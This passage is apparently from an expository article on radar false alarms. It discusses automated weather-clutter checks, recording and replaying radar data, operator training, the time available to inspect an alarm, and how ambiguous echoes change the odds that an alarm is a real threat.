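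Cullen lists several weaknesses in this check. The same layer of air may bend the other radar's beam, and its data may be several minutes old. Weather radars also do not scan steeply enough to cover storms close to them, so the software has to leave that area unchanged or risk deleting real weather. At the 45 airports due to get the system, the corrected map would go to supervisors, who would have to pass the information to controllers by voice, so the automated check could still add to people's workload.

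A different kind of sensor is less likely to produce the same errors as the radar. Bent radar beams do not affect a camera, for instance, but thick cloud blocks its view.

### Recording and training

Recorded data can help during an alarm only if someone can replay it immediately, but it lets engineers find out later what went wrong. The FAA found the gyrocopter's track by going back through recorded data. Cullen could not test his software on most of the two years because the laboratory had not kept both the unedited and edited weather maps for those periods.

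Continuous recording at the Point Mugu rate would fill 864 gigabytes a day, and receiver samples could take several times as much. Saving only the minutes around each alarm takes less space but discards data on targets that the radar missed. Saving some randomly chosen periods as well seems a reasonable compromise, because it lets engineers look for misses too.

The same recordings could train operators. The life-support experiment suggests that seeing software fail could help them, though radar operators might not benefit as much as the students did. A useful course would mix false alarms with real targets, because trainees who saw only false alarms could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Someone would first have to establish what each echo was, and operators would need time away from their watch. Trained operators could still misread unfamiliar echoes, like those over Washington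 in 1952.

### When inspection cannot help

Sometimes there is no time to look. If a target first appears at distance D and approaches at speed v, and the defence needs r seconds to respond, the time left for checking is

D/v − r

A missile detected at 30 kilometres and flying at 300 metres a second arrives in 100 seconds. If the response takes 60 seconds, only 40 remain for a check that takes 90. Commanders have to decide beforehand what the crew should do in such a case. A drone detected at the same distance and flying at 50 metres a second leaves nine minutes, but at 36 alarms an hour, the average wait and the check together would use more than eight of them.

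In other cases the operator has time to inspect the raw data, but they are as ambiguous as the alarm. The odds that the alarm is a threat should be multiplied by how much more likely a threat is than clutter to produce the echoes. Suppose an alarm has a 10 per cent chance of being a drone. If a drone is twice as likely as rain to produce the echoes, the chance rises to 18 per cent. If both are equally likely to produce them, as they might be when a drone drifts with a shower, the chance stays at 10 per cent however long the operator studies the echoes. Only new information could change it, such as a later scan, a different frequency or a camera.

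A check is also wasted if nothing it could find would change the decision. If the crew would respond to anything with more than a 5 per cent chance of being a drone, checking this alarm is worthwhile only if the video might show something at least 2.1 times as likely to come from rain as from a drone.
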